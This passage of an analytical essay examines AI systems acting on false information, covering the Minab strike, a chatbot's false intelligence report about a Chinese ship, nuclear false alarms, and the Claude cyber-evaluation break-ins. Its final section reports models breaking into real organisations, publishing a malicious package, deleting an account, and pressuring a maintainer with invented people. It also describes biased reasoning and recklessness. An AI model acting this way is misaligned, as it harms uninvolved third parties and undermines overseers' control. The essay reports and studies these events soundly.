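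Accounts of Claude's part differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A point of interest may become a target after further work, so loose wording could explain some of the difference.

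The effect on volume is clearer. Manson puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days and quotes Cooper's assurance that a human always makes the final decision. Manson worries that the steps before that decision now move so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check them.

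### The dispute over AI's role

The first official accounts attributed the strike to human error. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame and thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

Albergotti's sources went further and argued that AI would probably have prevented the strike. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base would have come from a list that people had compiled over decades. Human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite pictures or failed to enter them in the database. A system that could read far more material might have found the school with an ordinary internet search. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

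Bloomberg's September investigation, which cites people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, attributes a larger role in the strike to Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary of the findings, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much, an example of automation bias. According to Erfan, some of them also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site, and Central Command's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one.

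Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI goes well beyond the evidence.

All the accounts agree that the false label came from a database that people maintained, and that people approved the strike. They disagree about what happened in between. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight here because its sources had taken part in the review of this target. Albergotti published 18 days after the attack and relied largely on people describing how such targets normally reach a commander. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and someone inside the military might prefer to see a contractor's software blamed.

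Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". This may well describe the company's obligations accurately. But if some of Maven's users believed the system was checking the age and consistency of its data, and Palantir believed this was the military's job, each side was relying on the other for a check that neither carried out.

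CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are hard to reconcile fully. CNN's sources described repeated warnings about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's described staff who wrongly expected Maven to warn them. The accounts could both be right if the warnings appeared in a different program, or went to senior commanders rather than the staff who used Maven. A general notice that many Iranian records were old would also be much easier to dismiss than a message that a particular building had a playground.

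### Whether this was an AI failure

The label on the building was out of date, and the analyst's 2019 observation was hidden. But the school appeared in satellite images and public listings, and at least one person in American intelligence had worked out what it was. A far more capable AI system with access only to the MIDB would have started from the same false label, while an ordinary one with a web search and an instruction to look for civilians might have found the school in minutes.

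The case is a poorer fit for the premise that AI systems fail to notice gaps in what they know. If CNN's sources are right, software flagged the records as old and senior officers went ahead anyway. Making the system better at detecting gaps in its information would then not have helped unless the warning was also harder to override.

People can make this kind of mistake without AI. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". The Minab strike closely resembles this case, including the assumption that somebody else had done the checking.

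AI may have contributed by increasing the number of targeting decisions. Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". As with the thousand warehouses, more decisions mean more mistakes, and having less time for each decision makes mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. Nobody has published how many of the other first-day targets rested on equally old data, so the size of this effect is unknown.

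Nothing made public suggests that Maven malfunctioned or that it chose to attack the school. The strike therefore counts as an AI failure only if the term covers people trusting an AI system's output too much. The imperfect-information argument covers such cases, because its first premise includes systems whose judgement people act on. If Bloomberg's account is correct, Minab supports the weak version of the argument, because a system of present-day ability, with no hostile aims, helped an outdated record lead to more than 150 deaths. The system was also in military use, one of the two settings that Shah and colleagues exempted from their view that mistakes are unlikely to cause the gravest harm.

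The strike is much weaker support for the strong version of the claim. Correcting one database entry in 2019 would probably have saved the school, whatever software the military used later. Poor record-keeping or hurried commanders could explain nearly all of the known facts without giving AI a central role.

### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* on 22 September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has added more publicly available information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures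 for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes give some support to Albergotti's sources, who thought that AI could catch such errors. They also suggest that this kind of check was missing before the war at least partly because the military hadn't asked for it. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

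The changes may not help much. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a false entry remains until a person fixes it. Air Force Times reports that in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has changed a great deal since then, and recognising a vehicle is a different task from noticing that a barracks has become a school. But Central Command has not published any test of the new checks. The checks will also produce more warnings, and the commanders in CNN's account had already bypassed existing ones.

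The secrecy around the investigation may also have slowed learning. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, even though the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. As of early July, Central Command had also not requested the DIA's usual in-depth review of the intelligence. A US official disputed the criticism and told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

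The investigating officer submitted findings in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. More than three weeks after the elections, it had still not appeared. By comparison, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. The report could settle whether Maven recommended the school as a target, whether anyone vetted the intelligence, and who saw the warnings that it was out of date.

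## False alarms: the Chinese ship report of 2026 and the nuclear alerts of 1979 and 1983

The outdated record at Minab contributed to more than 150 deaths. Far more people could die if a false fact started a war between nuclear powers, and one may have come fairly close to doing so in the spring of 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in the CNN exclusive *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an AI-assisted intelligence report that wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. American forces, then at war with Iran, prepared to intercept the ship.

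CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and other outlets repeated its account without adding sources of their own. The details below therefore depend entirely on what those four people said.

### How the claim about the ship spread

The report's author was an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees America's special forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which the analyst entered into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

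CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told the network that the two are not necessarily very different.

Commanders treated the report as accurate. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of the operation, in which two of four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation was to begin, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called the operation off. It remains unclear why they re-examined the report.

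Neither the Pentagon nor its Pacific branch responded to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The military has therefore neither confirmed the story nor given a different account.

### The chatbot's error and the analyst's

The chatbot misidentified the cargo, but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to tell how bad the mistake was. Many pumps, valves and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses. If the ship carried any of these, the chatbot made an error that people make too. In 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes bound for Iraq were for enriching uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for rockets. If nothing in the data suggested nuclear parts,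 the chatbot made them up. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* assumes this second explanation and calls the episode a hallucination. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", which would fit either explanation.

The analyst failed to catch the mistake before passing the answer on. The analyst also seems not to have told readers that a chatbot had identified the cargo, since officials had to investigate to find this out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, points out that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product. A rough note headed "the chatbot thinks" would have prompted questions. The second use of AI removed a reason to doubt the first one's answer, though it added no false facts as far as anyone has reported.

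Mixing sources may have made matters worse. Intelligence officers normally trust a claim more when open records and intercepted messages both support it. Here a single program had read both and drawn one conclusion, so readers of its report may have mistaken that one interpretation for agreement between two sources.

The case fits the imperfect-information argument, though better for the commanders than for the chatbot. The commanders did not know that a chatbot had played a part in the claim. The chatbot may have had all the information it needed to identify the cargo but misread it.

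It was probably reasonable to begin preparing. If the ship really had been carrying nuclear components, waiting could have meant losing it, and aircraft can turn back. Under the threshold rule, the report could justify launching aircraft but still fall far short of justifying an armed boarding. The weakness was that the careful reading came so late.

The analyst's superiors also had few common rules to enforce. The Pentagon's principles for AI require systems to be traceable and reliable, but Schuler notes that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and safety procedures and share no single standard for verifying AI output. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

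The number of people who could make the same mistake is growing. Under a strategy released in January, the Pentagon aims to give leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their most advanced systems on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

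CNN presented the episode as a more immediate danger than AI going "out of control", which is close to the strong version of the imperfect-information argument. A researcher's public resignation from Anthropic earlier that month, over fears that AI could escape human control, helps to explain the comparison. One cancelled operation can't establish which danger is greater, but it shows that acting on imperfect information had already gone as far as launching aircraft.

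### Whether it "almost started a war"

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". A war would have required the Americans to board the ship, someone to resist or China to retaliate, and both governments then to keep escalating. Each of these steps was possible but not certain.

A similar false alarm occurred in 1993, long before today's chatbots, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. The Chinese government was furious, but no fighting followed. However, the search took place by agreement, and an armed boarding during a war would have been much more dangerous.

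*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes two Chinese analysts on the episode. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for joint arrangements to stop technical failures from turning into security crises, which he said would not require either side to share military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime's research institute, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Such checking also ended the most alarming false alert of the 1970s.

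### The NORAD alarm of 1979

Shortly before 11 a.m. Washington time on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The picture was highly realistic because it came from a simulation. Data for testing the system's response to a Soviet attack had got into the live warning computers, which displayed it as real.

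The alarm triggered a preliminary warning to missile crews, and about ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without the president on board. Senior duty officers held a conference to assess the threat.

The officers then checked the raw data from the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles. The data showed no attack, and after about six minutes they concluded that the alarm was false.

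The apparent attack was enormous, as American planners expected a Soviet first strike to be, so its size gave the officers little help in judging whether it was real. They could recognize the false alarm because they could check the sensors, which did not depend on the computers that had gone wrong. If they had only been able to compare screens, they would have found several headquarters in agreement, because all of them were displaying the same test data.

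NORAD afterwards built a separate facility so that it would not have to run tests on the live system. That dealt with that fault, but in June 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip produced new warnings of attack. The officers became suspicious because the numbers of missiles kept changing and the displays at different command posts did not match, but a less erratic fault would have been harder to spot.

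### Petrov's decision in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. An alarm sounded, and the system indicated that the United States had launched a missile. It soon showed four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

The alarm came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders were worried about new American missiles due to arrive in Western Europe. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

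He later gave several reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would do limited damage and invite a devastating reply. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Specialists saw no missile in the satellite images. Ground radar had not detected anything either, but this was weak evidence at first because any missiles would not yet have come within its range. He therefore had to decide before the best independent check was available. The radars continued to show nothing, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

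Some invented numbers show why the count of five mattered. Suppose that on any night that autumn there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an American first strike and a 1 in 100 chance that the new satellites would raise a false alarm. If an alarm sounded, the chance that an attack was under way would be about 1%. Now suppose that a false alarm would show only a handful of missiles half the time, but a real first strike would do so only 1% of the time. Once Petrov saw five missiles, the chance of a real attack would have fallen to about 0.02%.

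Petrov was far less certain than that, and later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. His expectations could also have been wrong. Soviet leaders feared a small, sudden strike on Moscow that would kill them before they could respond, and such a strike might have begun with only a few missiles. Strong prior beliefs can also cause people to dismiss true warnings. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence played down clear signs of an Egyptian and Syrian attack because it was convinced that Egypt was not ready for war.

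Most of what outsiders know about that night comes from interviews that Petrov and his former commander gave in the 1990s or later. People disagree about how much depended on him. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became an expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and given only minutes to decide. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would ever have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of data from a single system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the American side, at least, did look for a second source during the 1979 alarm.

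### AI in nuclear warning and decision support

Nuclear states have concentrated on keeping AI away from the decision to launch. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making but "remain subordinate" to human authority.

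In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, supports these commitments but considers them incomplete. He worries that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make nuclear decisions. A president could keep sole control of the launch order and still give it because of a faulty assessment.

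The commitments are also weaker than they may sound. Shanahan calls the agreement with China nonbinding. France, Britain and the United States promised in a 2022 paper to maintain human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would cover intelligence and warning, but the paper does not mention AI. A draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included similar language, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

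As of September 2025, Shanahan knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought indirect use was all but certain. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors, databases and intelligence tools feed or could feed into them. An error in one of these could pass through several others before it reached a leader, who might not know that AI was involved.

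Shanahan considered language models an underestimated risk for this reason. An analyst can use one to prepare an assessment that later becomes part of nuclear planning, even though the models seem remote from nuclear weapons. He proposed that officials should have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Chinese ship report came several months later and reached commanders in the way he had described, although it concerned a boarding rather than a nuclear strike. With a disclosure rule, the commanders would have known from the first page that they were reading a chatbot's conclusion.

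Disclosure alone may not be enough if AI eventually contributes to nearly every report, because readers soon stop noticing a label that appears on everything. Showing which claims came from a model and linking each to its evidence would be more useful, since a reader could then check the manifest without repeating the whole analysis.

AI could also make false alarms less likely. Shanahan acknowledges that it might improve early warning and give leaders a clearer picture of what an adversary is doing. A system that compared satellite images with radar data and the position of the sun might well have recognised the reflections of 1983 at once. But a program that merges all the sensor data into one assessment could also hide discrepancies between the readings. Anyone checking an AI system's conclusion would need the separate feeds, as the officers did in 1979.

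In some scenarios, leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to launch before incoming missiles landed, which limits what any of these checks can do. Shanahan expects automation bias to be especially strong under such pressure, and doubts that anyone would have time to ask how AI had shaped the intelligence. He therefore wants governments to study these connections before a crisis. An adversary might also create false information deliberately, for example by faking a recording of a leader or manipulating the signs that analysts watch for.

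### War games with language models

Researchers cannot test AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they use simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three are now well behind the best available models. They played 21 games against one another, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, and could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

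In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear attacks on cities were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced losing before a deadline.

The part of the study most relevant to false alarms involved accidents. In 86% of the games, at least one action turned out more severe than the model had intended, and its opponent had to judge, without being told, whether the escalation was deliberate. But Payne mainly tested how models compete. He did not give them a false missile warning to see whether they would question it, so the study does not allow a comparison with Petrov.

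Simulations like this are a poor guide to real behaviour. A language model faces no consequences when an imaginary city is destroyed, and may treat the exercise as fiction or as a game to win. A menu with many nuclear options also suggests that players should consider using them. The simulation consisted of only 21 games with one basic set-up, and a different description of the crisis could have produced quite different results. No government is known to have given a language model the authority that Payne's models had.

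The first objection also applies to people, who know that a war game isn't real, so it helps to compare people and models in the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models that simulated teams of such experts. Their choices overlapped considerably, but the models could be more aggressive than the people, and changes to the scenario affected the models significantly. This suggests that the game setting doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour, though the comparison doesn't show what either group would do in a real crisis.

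Shanahan calls exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient", because no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. Payne's results are best read as a reason not to assume that a language model's output will reflect the reluctance that has kept leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. They can't be used to estimate the chance of a nuclear war.

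### What a near miss can prove

An optimist can say the safeguards worked, because officials found the false claim about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it. A pessimist can reply that the claim passed every earlier stage and that planes were already flying. To decide between them, we would need to know why the officials looked again. If the military always reviews the intelligence before boarding a ship, the review worked as designed, but the error came much closer to causing a boarding if officials checked only because someone happened to feel uneasy.

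A near miss can prove that a particular kind of failure is possible. The 1979 alert showed that test data could appear as a real attack at several headquarters at once, which an engineer might until then have argued was impossible. If CNN's sources are right, the ship report shows that a chatbot's mistake can enter official intelligence and start a military operation.

A small number of false alarms ending without war is weak evidence that the risk was acceptably low. A 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 151 false alarms in the American warning system over 18 months, four of which were serious enough to raise the alert level of bombers or missiles. None led to war. But if each of those four had carried a one in four chance of war, there would still have been about a 32% chance of avoiding it. If each of the 151 had carried a 1% chance, the chance of avoiding war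 would have been about 22%.

The public record of near misses is also incomplete. Governments keep many of them secret, and as with the incidents that Perez counted, errors that someone stops in time are less likely to be reported. Nobody outside the military knows how many AI-assisted intelligence reports it produces or how many contain serious mistakes, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the ship case. The record of nuclear alarms is also biased toward those that ended well, because a full nuclear exchange might leave no historians to count the alarm that caused it.

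No information error caused a catastrophe by itself in these cases. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 could have done so only if leaders had believed the warning and ordered a launch before the missing radar tracks showed it was false. The mistaken judgement about Iraq's aluminium tubes did contribute to the 2003 invasion, because it supported the Bush administration's public case for war. But the administration was already inclined to invade, and it had months to listen to the experts who disagreed. False information is most dangerous when it confirms what leaders already fear or want, or when they have too little time to check it.

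## Claude's break-ins to real systems during simulated tests

People made the final decisions at Minab and during the false alarms, but in tests that became public in July 2026, AI models acted on false information by themselves. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models could reach the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

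Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins mainly to the faulty set-up. Six weeks later, after experimenting on the models, it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This matters for the imperfect-information argument because supplying more evidence will help a system that lacks it but may not stop one that discounts it.

### The exercises and the open connection

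All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The models had their ordinary safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products, to find out what they were capable of.

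Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the exercises. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open, and neither knew. Anthropic's instructions also didn't limit where a model could look for the flag. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic began checking its old tests after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems, at three organisations. It reported these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

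On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious.

### What the models did

The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, to reach its fictional target. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was online for a little under an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to test them. One of them leaked its login details, which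 the model used to enter the firm's live database.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 failed actions against the intended target, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded that company's user records and deleted a user's account. Claude attacked the same company in three other runs of the exercise.

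An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the machine, the model mistook unrelated computers for other contestants' targets and broke into one of them. It later identified the name of a real company, labelled the company out of scope and stopped.

In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target. It correctly concluded that the exercise was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information.

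Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had concealed its actions or had any aim beyond the flag.

### From "operational failure" to misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The models had been told something false, and realistic detail did not prove that a target was real, because designers of such exercises include it deliberately. The company was also somewhat encouraged by the differences between the models. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models it then knew were involved, had carried on after recognising a real system, whereas the newest had stopped.

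By 31 August, Anthropic had partly changed its diagnosis. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it suspected Claude of motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, but still thought that the false briefing had contributed.

In its September assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned and named two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims in July about what the models believed, based only on what they had written. The September diagnosis is less flattering than July's to a company that sells these models, so it is a little easier to believe.

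The July view implies that a false briefing misled a capable system. If so, the model should lose confidence in the briefing as contrary signs accumulate, and change course when it gets plain evidence. Suppose the briefing leads the model to start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would bring the odds down to about even.

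The September view is that pursuing the flag biased how the model interpreted the evidence. If so, extra evidence should have little effect, most of the errors should favour continuing, and the same model should judge the same evidence better when it has no task to complete.

Investigators can test these predictions by restarting the language model from any point in the record, changing one detail and seeing what it does. They can repeat this as many times as they like, which would be impossible with a human suspect. Anthropic calls this method resampling.

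### The same evidence with and without the task

Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without the rest of the record, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because the copies were answering a direct question, while the 1% counts the model's unprompted remarks. The model made no comment either way on 27% of its actions, but on 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, so silence explains less than half of the gap.

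A more serious objection is that the copies saw each result without its context, which included the briefing. Someone whose employer has said "this is only a drill" will reasonably interpret smoke differently from a passer-by. Some of the gap between 79% and 1% may therefore reflect justified trust in the instructions. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but it can't by itself show why the model failed to do so during the run.

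Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. That share fell to around 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the package went online, at about action 1,400. The briefing stayed the same throughout, and a model that had merely been misled should have acknowledged the possibility more often as it saw more of the real internet.

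Mythos 5 took even the security firms' scanners that installed its package for scripted actors in a simulation. A sufficiently good simulation would look real in every detail, so no detail could count against this theory. But explaining everything this way requires assuming that somebody had copied a large part of the internet for one exercise.

Claude also took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged, but the date was correct. A model's training data stops some time before its release, so its sense of the present is always somewhat out of date. This seems to be why Claude thought the date was fake.

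The research model did better, though it was also biased. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to a real system. The model itself had labelled 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and most of the rest as ambiguous. The evidence was more mixed than in Mythos 5's case, since some replies arrived implausibly fast for the real internet. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

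### Making reality plain

Anthropic then edited the record and restarted Mythos 5 from the moment before it committed to publishing the package, adding technical details that suggested either a real system or a fake one. When the details suggested a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whichever details it saw. In one replay it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

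The added evidence affected what Mythos 5 said it believed, but made no clear difference to what it did. This suggests that a lack of information was not the only problem.

When Anthropic added a line explicitly saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The false-briefing view therefore still has some support. The model was willing to avoid a target when it could not deny that the target was real, but it needed clearer proof than is usually available in the real world.

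Reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task also had an effect, but it wore off quickly. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its record, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs what came before it.

The model's answers to Anthropic's questions also bear on whether it was reckless. At one point, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. This response was typical of the cases where it had acknowledged some possibility of real harm. In 56% of those cases, it responded to the follow-up question by saying that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7% of them.

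Mythos 5 acted recklessly even if it sincerely believed there was a 5% chance that the target was real. By the threshold rule from the warehouse example, someone who is 95% sure that a target is simulated should attack it only if breaking into a real company would be less than 19 times as bad as leaving the exercise unfinished. Leaving an exercise unfinished does almost no harm, so a real break-in would exceed that limit. Mythos 5 also never tested systematically whether its surroundings were real, though checking would have taken little effort.

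Anthropic also tried to find out whether Mythos 5 believed its environment was simulated when it said so. One tool turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions, and these showed signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. The tool sometimes makes things up, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

### The model that stopped

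In July, the research model's decision to stop looked like the best news about the break-ins. Anthropic later restarted the model from the same point many times, letting it take up to ten further actions, and it backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

The model's reaction depended on the evidence. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, but it backed off every time Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

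How worrying the 5.5% is depends on whether the chances of stopping are independent. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If the same reasoning carried over from one decision to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, one good outcome in one run could not support the claim that newer models behaved better.

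A different change had a much larger effect. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible, and gave it a command to do so. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When it got the same option later, after it had started debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. Some of the harm came from systems that had no way to report that they were stuck. The January incident also supports this, since the early Opus 4.6 tried to quit before it attacked anyone outside the exercise.

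### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Unlike the other models, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company. When Anthropic questioned it at various points during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the system. It usually assumed that the organisers had an arrangement with the company.

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The model went on to interact with the company's system in 67% of replays when an added record showed that the business had existed for years, and in 69% without that record. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading without changing anything. A direct note from the operator that access was prohibited cut the rate to zero.

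This is much closer to the pattern that the imperfect-information argument predicts. The model didn't know the decisive fact, that nobody had given permission, and it changed course when it learned this. It also failed to notice that it lacked this information, which is the argument's third premise. In replays of the key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it was allowed in only 1.5% of cases. But when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

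### Mythos 5 with the internet switched on

In a separate incident, the same model misbehaved without the false claim about internet access, which makes the incident something like a control case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access in its own hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Mythos 5 tried in July to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

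The comparison is imperfect because in some runs AISI's instructions wrongly led the model to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

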